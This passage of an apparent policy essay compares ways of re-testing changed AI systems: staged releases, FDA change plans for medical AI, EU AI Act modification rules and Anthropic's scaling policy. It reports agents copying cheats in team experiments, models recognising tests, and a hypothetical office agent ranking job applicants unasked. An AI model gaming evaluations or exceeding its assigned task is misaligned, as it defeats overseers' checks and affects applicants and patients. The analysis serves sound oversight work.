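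In April, Anthropic tested whether Claude refused harmful election requests and helped with legitimate ones, and Claude scored nearly perfectly. A model could pass every one of those checks and still give a voter last year's registration deadline, so the scores don't contradict the nonprofit's findings.

### Staged release, monitoring and tests drawn from real traffic

Developers can avoid some of these problems by gathering evidence from a staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first. If a model is normally used ten million times a day, a release to 1 per cent of users gives about 100,000 uses a day. A fault that affects one use in a thousand would occur about 100 times on the first day, and one that affects one use in a million would occur about once every ten days. The requests are real, so it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test.

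However, somebody has to notice the failures. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o missed the sycophancy because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers. A voter who is given the wrong deadline may also be satisfied with the answer until it is too late. A short trial can miss harm that builds up over weeks, and a trial with a few agents may end before any of them produces a cheat that the others could copy. Waiting for the first example gives no protection against a fault that could cause a disaster.

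Monitoring continues after the full release, so it can catch faults that are too rare or too slow to show up in a trial. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-4o this way, two days after the rollout finished. But monitoring reveals a fault only after the public has been exposed to it, whereas a shipyard cuts production test plates off a vessel and breaks them before the vessel goes into service.

With teams of agents, even quick detection may not be enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the cheats in the record, almost all marked as rejected, and 34 per cent of these agents cheated too. In another experiment, the timing of a warning made a large difference. When an honest agent posted one in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already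 accepted it. Vaid suggests that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

Developers can also build tests from real conversations. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the developer removes the chatbot's last answer from a conversation and has the new model write another. The requests are far more representative than invented ones, and the developer can look for faults before anyone receives the answers. The method could have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy if someone had thought to score the answers for it.

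The conversations may still contain clues that they are tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original conversation affected whether other models took it for a test. The effect remained even after the researchers removed the last nine messages and had another model rewrite them. They recommend using conversations written by models from the same family as the model being tested.

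A replayed conversation also stops at the new answer, because the real user never saw it. The method therefore can't show whether a chatbot would reinforce someone's anger over the next twenty messages. It is weakest when an operator adds a new tool, since the old conversations contain no examples of the tool's output.

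## The FDA's pre-approved change plans for medical AI

Makers of medical AI in the United States can agree with their regulator, the FDA, on tests for some updates they have not yet built. They set out these tests in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews along with the device. The maker may then release any update the plan covers without asking the agency again, provided the update passes the agreed tests.

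Without such a plan, a maker must file a new submission before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", in the words of a regulation quoted in FDA guidance. Retraining a model can easily count as such a change, but it is the main way to improve the model as hospitals collect more data. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that makers generally lock their models once a regulator authorises them.

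### The law and the guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper. The first ones appeared as early as 2020, according to an alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 360e–4*, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan, but the device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes.

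Another clause stops unreviewed updates from becoming the standard for other devices. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a PCCP, the new device's maker must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one updated under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

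The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, replacing a 2024 version of the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios in the new version, but the 2024 version also had both. The FDA's separate guidance on plans for all kinds of device, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, was still a draft in May 2026.

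The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to the 2024 version, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling it across state lines would then be illegal, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.

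The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker plans and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. These changes may include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another model of scanner, or improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether software will install updates without human review. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but suggests setting clear boundaries on them.

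The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker must also set the passing score in advance.

For the patient monitor, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must also stay within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank in its example. Suppose the original detects 90 per cent of unstable patients and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the new version must be shown to detect at least 85 per cent. If it detects 356 of 400 such patients, its sensitivity is 89 per cent, and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is:

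0.89 − 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 400) = 0.859

The update passes. If the maker had tested only 100 unstable patients and the software had detected 89, the sensitivity would have been the same, but the lower end would have been 0.829 and the update would have failed. The protocol therefore needs to set the size of the test as well as the margin.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which would expose a gradual decline. If each update lowered sensitivity by 2 points, every version would be within 5 points of the one before it, but the third update would bring sensitivity down to 84 per cent, 6 points below the original.

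The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose changes had each tested well alone, is a good argument for the combined assessment.

### What must stay fixed

The law requires every planned change to keep a 510(k) device substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA adds that all planned changes must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, should stay within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. The FDA says it would struggle to judge most changes to those indications in advance.

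The FDA's examples pair changes that a plan covers with changes that need a new submission:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms with about the same sensitivity | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care staff | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
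| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs as well |

In the patient monitor example, the maker discovers the new ability by accident while retraining the model. The maker still needs a new submission to advertise it, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the planned change stays the same, but the maker can't obtain the reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer) it promised to use, so it can't release the update under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

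If an update misses its passing score, the maker must record the failure and may not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for something like a corrupted file, but it gives a maker under commercial pressure a reason to look for an excuse. Unlike Section IX's rule for welders who retest immediately, the FDA's guidance doesn't require an extra passing result.

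### Updating a device that diagnoses lung scarring

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it with a PCCP through the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that the maker released under this plan.

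One of the plan's two documents lists the permitted types of change, and the other sets out how to develop and test them. For this update, the maker retrained the model and tested it on a locked set of cases. No patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for overall sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. Before release, the maker also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

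Clairity's software, authorised in 2025, is an example of why that last check matters. It estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram. According to Innolitics' *DEN240047* (2025), the maker tested it on 77,511 examinations from 44,112 patients. The target was an AUROC of 0.64, and the software scored 0.70. If a change plan for such a device kept 0.64 as its only target, the maker could give doctors a worse model that scored 0.66 and still passed the test.

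If Fibresolve's maker trained the software to look for lung cancer in the same scans, the device would have a new purpose, and the maker would need a new submission no matter how well the software performed. The FDA reaches the same conclusion in its example of feeding-tube software that finds collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes.

### A range for one product

A qualified range lets a shop weld one-inch plate without ever testing a one-inch coupon. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker has to test every update and meet the plan's passing score, and skips only the FDA's review of the results. A PCCP is therefore closer to how ASME handles a change in an essential variable, where the shop has to test again but signs the record itself.

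ASME's committee sets the same limits for every firm, whereas the maker of an AI device proposes limits for one product and the FDA decides whether to accept them. Individual limits suit AI better because researchers haven't found groups of models in which a test result for one model reliably applies to the others. Like a declared change envelope, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) commits a developer in advance to what an update may affect, but it also requires a regulator's agreement.

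The disadvantage is that makers can't easily learn from each other. ASME's 2025 variable for weaving applied to every firm's new qualifications, but if one AI maker discovers that a scanner's new software makes its model inaccurate, other makers' plans don't automatically include that condition. FDA reviewers could raise the problem when they assess later plans, but the maker may leave the details out of its public documents as a trade secret.

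### How many makers use the plans

Most AI devices don't have a PCCP. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. These figures don't show which kinds of change are most common.

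Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and also found that most makers don't use PCCPs. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. That may be true, but some makers may have no updates planned, and others may not yet know which they will want. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on plans to bring PCCPs into European device law, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate changes when they apply.

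Two American trade associations wanted the FDA to allow a wider range of changes. *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA's draft guidance for PCCPs* (McCarty, 2024) reports that they criticized the limits in the draft guidance covering all devices. A wider range would make the plans more useful, but the FDA would know less about the changes it was approving.

Doctors and patients can find it hard to learn what a plan allows. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the test methods, the required performance and how users will hear about updates. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the public summary for Apple's software for detecting irregular heart rhythms with a watch describes a list of software changes that define "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms. A doctor can't tell from that phrase how far the algorithms may change,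 although it sounds like a qualified range.

Citeline also quotes a complaint that it was hard to find out which devices had plans and what the plans contained. The consultancy Innolitics now offers a search tool that can filter for devices with PCCPs.

Public summaries often omit basic facts about the test patients as well. Summaries reported the patients' sex for only 73 of the 168 devices from 2024, and race or ethnicity for only 26. A hospital may therefore have no way to judge whether a device's original test applies to its patients, let alone the tests of later updates.

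### Reused test data and changing patients

A maker with a PCCP may want to use the same test data for several updates, because collecting and labelling new cases is expensive. But each use gives another unsuitable version a chance to pass by luck. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the maker tries 20 such versions. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be:

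1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The combined chance would be lower if the versions made similar mistakes, and higher if developers studied the failures and adjusted the next version to suit those cases.

The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it, but doesn't limit how many times they can use it. A maker could reduce the risk by having a separate team hold the data and report only a pass or a fail, although each result still reveals a little about the data. It is safer to run the original, the latest version and the update on the same new patients and compare all three.

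A device can also become less accurate without any update, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating older patients. A slow decline may go unnoticed. The FDA collects reports of harmful events, but *AEGIS* points out that gradual deterioration doesn't count as a reportable event.

A maker can name such a decline in its PCCP as a trigger for retraining. The FDA also asks how the maker will monitor the device in use and whether it has a plan for restoring an earlier version. But the FDA doesn't treat an unused PCCP as a violation, so a maker could have permission to correct a worsening model and not do so. Its general duties as a manufacturer would still apply.

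### Devices that write their own answers

These plans work best when a device's answer is clearly right or wrong. They are harder to apply to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The FDA noted in 2024 that devices using generative AI may give different outputs for the same input and often rely on models that change rapidly. In August 2026 it asked for views on these problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but proposed no policy.

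Many generative devices will use a model from another company. If that supplier updates the model, the device could behave differently even if its maker follows the PCCP exactly. According to Covington, the FDA expects the maker to evaluate the finished device and asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could cite in their own submissions.

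Grading is also difficult because a maker may need to check thousands of written answers. A common solution is to have another language model judge them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on PCCPs sets no validation thresholds for such judges. If the maker uses the same judge to choose an update and then to test it, the update may pass because it fits the judge's biases. The user ratings in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

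The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selected. This would make frequent updates slower and more expensive, although clinicians might need to grade only a sample. The paper acknowledges that research on judges is at an early stage and that its own proposals need testing.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. This would work well for faults that the maker can detect quickly and reverse. It would work poorly for advice that leads a patient to delay treatment, because the harm might not appear for months.

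RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. Formal rules could take years, since the FDA issued its first final guidance on PCCPs for AI more than five years after its 2019 discussion paper. Covington expects that individual authorisations could shape policy in the meantime, as they did with the early PCCPs.

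## When the EU AI Act requires a changed system to be assessed again

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in most parts of the economy, also lets companies plan changes in advance and make them without a new assessment. In the United States, the FDA must accept a device maker's list of planned changes before the maker can rely on it, but under the AI Act, the company that makes a system can usually approve its own list.

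### Who assesses a high-risk system, and from when

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or recognising people's emotions from their faces. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one for medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

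Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment. This means showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration that the system meets them.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
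|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as ranking job applicants | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex III biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | The provider if it follows official EU standards throughout, otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

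These dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start applying that August, but the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026. No provider has yet had to reassess a changed system under these rules, so any account of how they will work is partly a prediction.

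For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company has to check the assessment, whereas the Pressure Equipment Directive requires outside approval of many welding procedures.

A company can still find faults by assessing its own system. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the emotion-recognition program from an art installation, in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, and assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version's data included too little information about people's race and age to show whether the program worked equally well for everyone. Testing also revealed reliability problems that a review of the documents could have missed. The researchers fixed these faults, and the new version met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two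 of the catalogue's six areas they examined. A company with a launch date might be less thorough than these researchers, who had no product to sell.

Unlike a welding shop's PQR, a notified body's certificate expires. Article 44 of the Act limits it to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and renewal requires a reassessment.

### What counts as a substantial modification

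A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider predetermined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

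Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider who makes a substantial modification becomes the system's provider and has to do the new assessment. The same applies to a business that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose.

Section IX lists the changes that require a new test, but the first trigger in the Act depends on a change's effect. A provider often can't tell whether a change has affected accuracy or bias without testing the changed system, so it may have to do much of the testing just to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

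The Act's wording adds to the uncertainty because its definition and Recital 128, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, set different tests. The definition requires that compliance actually be "affected", while the recital calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system as an example (both quoted in Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*). Almost any retraining may affect compliance. A recital can't override an article, but which wording a provider follows might depend on how cautious or impatient it is.

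A new assessment doesn't necessarily mean repeating everything. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for anything the modification didn't affect. Similarly, ASME sometimes requires a new toughness test but not new tension and bend tests. For AI, it is hard to show which parts a change didn't affect. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, a medical update also changed a tenth of a model's non-medical answers.

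As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Such lists would make the Act work more like Section IX.

### Three changes to a recruitment system

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has assessed it for that purpose. The following three changes build on this example.

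**Scheduled retraining.** Every year the vendor retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. Suppose the vendor described this schedule in the first assessment and promised that the system would shortlist women at no less than 90 per cent of the rate for men. The original model shortlists 30 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.97. If the retrained model shortlists 30 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.93 and the vendor can release it without a new assessment. If it shortlists only 26 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.87. The vendor didn't plan for that result, and it probably affects compliance, so the vendor must either discard the model or assess it again.

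The vendor chose the 90 per cent limit itself. It could have promised only 70 per cent and left itself more room, but it would then have had to justify that figure in its first assessment. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for providers. Because no regulator reviews most of these assessments in advance, a vendor has good reason to set wide limits.

**A customer's fine-tune.** The retailer's personnel department now fine-tunes the system on performance reviews and attendance records so that it can recommend existing staff for promotion. The vendor assessed the system only for outside applicants, and Annex III lists promotion decisions as a separate use. The retailer has therefore made a substantial modification and becomes the provider of the modified system.

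The vendor stops being the provider of that version but must still help. The European Union's 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes providing enough technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes, and giving the access needed for testing. A vendor that refuses may be fined. However, Schnurr finds no clear duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification.

The answer is less clear if the retailer fine-tunes the system on its own past hiring decisions and keeps using it to rank applicants for shop jobs. The purpose is the same, so the answer depends on whether the vendor planned for such fine-tuning and whether compliance has suffered. Fine-tuning on small, ordinary datasets has damaged models' safety training, so even a modest fine-tune may do harm.

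**A new system prompt.** Suppose the system runs on a language model, and the vendor adds a sentence to the system prompt telling it to favour applicants with no gaps in their employment. The model hasn't been retrained, but the system may now reject more women who took time off to raise children. Unless the vendor had planned for this change, the system probably needs a new assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt wouldn't require one. Schnurr lists revised system prompts, new tools and weaker filters among the changes that could alter a system's risks.

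A prompt can also make a system high-risk. If a company writes a template that makes a general chatbot rank CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even though the chatbot's weights haven't changed. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when an employee asks the office chatbot to compare two candidates' degrees. Counting every such use would turn thousands of employers into providers, but a lot of informal screening would fall outside the rules if none counted.

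### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose that a provider could assess. The Act instead gives the model's provider duties such as writing technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties. According to PYMNTS, the guidelines limit this to modifications that cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

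To make this easier to apply, the Commission added a threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations:

threshold = (3 × 10^25) / 3 = 10^25 operations

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights and 12.5 trillion training tokens would use 3 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a customer fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all:

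6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 operations

That is less than 1/400,000 of the threshold. The customer would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens to cross it, which hardly any business could afford.

Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, their threshold should be a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Oddly, this means a customer that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model above would be under the threshold if it knew the original figure, but over the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 if it didn't.

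The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that the original provider's later training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, because it is part of the same model's life cycle. The provider's existing duties continue throughout. A modifier that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its modification.

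### Whether compute is the right trigger

A compute threshold is practical because a company can calculate the compute before training starts, without running any evaluations, and two people given the same figures should reach the same answer. The threshold also spares small firms from writing documentation for a model they have barely altered.

Training compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a new system prompt or tool can change behaviour without any training compute. Unlike heat input in welding, the compute used in fine-tuning has no known relationship to the safety of the result.

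The law firm Orrick presents the threshold as a cut-off, while *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls it an "indicative rule of thumb" and treats significant change as the real test. If CMS is right, a company that uses little compute to strip the safety training from a powerful model could still become its provider, because this significantly changes the model's systemic risk. CMS's reading fits the Commission's wording better, but a company far below the threshold is unlikely to volunteer for the extra duties.

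The best defence of the threshold is that it determines only who has to document a model. A fine-tuned model inside a recruitment system still comes under the substantial-modification rule, however little compute the fine-tuning took. But a company could fine-tune a chatbot for a use the Act doesn't class as high-risk, such as ordinary conversation, accidentally weaken its refusals, and have no duty under either rule to assess it again.

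### When a safety report needs updating

The Act places further duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it send a safety report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

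Under the code's Measure 7.6, a developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code gives four examples:

- further training, new tools or more computing time per answer have materially changed what the model can do;
- people are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems;
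- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

Developers must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one they have already assessed. This rule matters mainly for models that keep changing, whereas the six-month limit for welders concerns disuse.

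The code's list resembles a set of essential variables more closely than the one-third rule does, because it includes tools and use as well as training. It also covers better test methods, which don't by themselves invalidate an old PQR under Section IX. Its weakness is the word "materially", which leaves the first judgement to the developer. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was subtle enough not to announce, so a developer in that position might also have seen no reason to update a report.

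CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies to enforce the Act. The office expects to use its formal powers, which began in August 2026, when those discussions fail.

### When a changed system is still the same system

Ferrario describes a hospital whose emergency department uses AI to sort patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds rules to protect older patients and a feature that explains each decision. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays about the same, and the provider insists that this is still the same system. Many doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

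Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if its purpose, the list of qualities it must have (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets them overall stay the same. The hospital's system fails this test unless its provider had planned the new rules and explanations from the start. Ferrario wants providers to publish the qualities, measurements and passing levels in a standard form, so that a regulator could check a claim that a system has remained the same.

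The proposal would make arguments like the hospital's easier to settle, but its overall score is risky. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one quality if the others stayed high, to avoid needless reassessments. ASME doesn't let a strong tension test result make up for a failed bend test. A triage system that becomes less fair to older patients shouldn't pass just because it has become more accurate for everyone else. Setting a minimum for each quality would prevent that kind of trade-off.

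Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. This matters if a vendor sells one program under several names and a fault appears in one of them, because a regulator must decide whether the others need fixing too. An amendment to the Act has made the question more important. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling others of the "same type and model" afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The amendment doesn't define "same type and model" for software.

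### Reasons to avoid a new assessment

Assessments cost money, so companies may look for changes that don't require a new one. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. They study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their examples, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that didn't legally count as genetically modified.

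An AI company could try the same thing by changing a model's behaviour with a long system prompt instead of fine-tuning. This shouldn't work for high-risk systems, because the Act defines substantial modification by the effect of a change, whatever the method. That is an advantage over a list of causes like Section IX's, which for years left out the effect of weaving.

A trigger based on effects has a different weakness, because a provider who doesn't look for an effect won't find one. The Act addresses this by requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

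A provider could also split a large change into many small ones, each too minor to count as a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of small updates adds up to one. The FDA's advice to compare each new version with the original serves the same purpose. But Schnurr also warns that a strict reading of the rule would discourage companies from improving their systems, and favors leaving routine updates outside it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that approach, were among the companies that gave support or input to the project, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, because a vendor that must pay for a new assessment each time it corrects a bias may put off the correction.

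The exemption for older systems creates a stronger form of the same problem. A vendor that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 can avoid the high-risk requirements as long as it leaves the design alone, but a significant improvement would make all of them apply. ASME also accepts old records, but the welding procedures they cover passed a test at the time, whereas an exempt AI system may never have had a conformity assessment. The EU set a final deadline of August 2, 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, but private employers have no deadline.

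### Updates that users can't see

A change can stay within the planned limits and still lead users to make mistakes. Doctors who work with a system for months learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell why the same input now gives a different answer. The Act doesn't require a new assessment for many such changes.

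Schnurr's example of a hospital with several connected AI systems shows how this could harm a patient. One system estimates the risk of surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds its alarm sooner for those rated as high-risk. The first system's provider then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. If the new version rates a patient as lower-risk than the old one did, the ward system will wait longer to sound the alarm. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, and the ward system's provider, which tested it with the old ratings, may not know that they have changed.

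Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers set thresholds in advance and notify users only when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. Thresholds could differ between users, since a ward doctor and a hospital's safety officer need different information. This would help the doctors, but when systems are connected, the provider would also have to notify the makers of any system that uses its output. The ward system's maker could then repeat its own tests before the hospital installed the update.

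### Systems that keep learning

The exemption in Article 43(4) suits a system whose provider can say in advance how it will change. This is much harder to do for AI agents, which may store notes from earlier tasks, learn from the results of their actions and start using tools in new ways. An agent's behaviour can become very different from what its provider tested without anyone releasing an update.

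Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour has drifted. This doesn't rule out every agent, because a provider could record what the agent stores and does, compare its behaviour with that of the assessed version, and restore that version if the agent goes outside the declared limits. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also recommend using controls outside the model to limit the agent's access, so that the limits hold even if the model's behaviour changes.

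An agent might also take on a high-risk task that nobody gave it. Schnurr considers an office assistant that can plan its own work and use the company's systems. If a manager asks it to fill a vacancy quickly, it might start ranking the applicants. Article 25 makes a company a provider when it changes a system's purpose, but in this case the company never decided to change it. Schnurr asks the AI Office to clarify who would be responsible. Until the AI Office does so, an employer could block the assistant's access to job applications.

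## AI developers' own re-testing rules, state laws and proposals for outside certifiers

The largest AI developers wrote their own rules for re-testing models before any law required it. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which describe how a company will look for catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds one. The frameworks mainly cover the most capable models, called frontier models. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, and the re-testing rules have changed a good deal.

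### Anthropic's fourfold trigger and its replacement

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for re-testing, much like a limit in a welding code. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company gave each model a preliminary assessment, then had to do a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed comprehensively. That meant either an improvement of "4x or more in Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment.

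Effective compute measures performance. A fourfold increase means the model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training compute. A developer could achieve this by doubling the compute and finding methods that use it twice as efficiently.

Small improvements also added up, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. If three successive releases each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6, the third would trigger an assessment:

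1.6^3 = 4.1

This measure didn't cover fine-tuning, and Anthropic had no metric for fine-tuning's effect, so it used a calendar interval of six months. Fine-tuning can remove refusals much faster than that, and Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples. Such a loss would not have changed Anthropic's results, because its assessments measured what a model could do if someone misused it, and its testers therefore used versions without safety training.

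The first version of Anthropic's policy set the re-testing interval at three months. Anthropic acknowledges in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may be true, but a welding shop can't extend a Section IX deadline after missing it.

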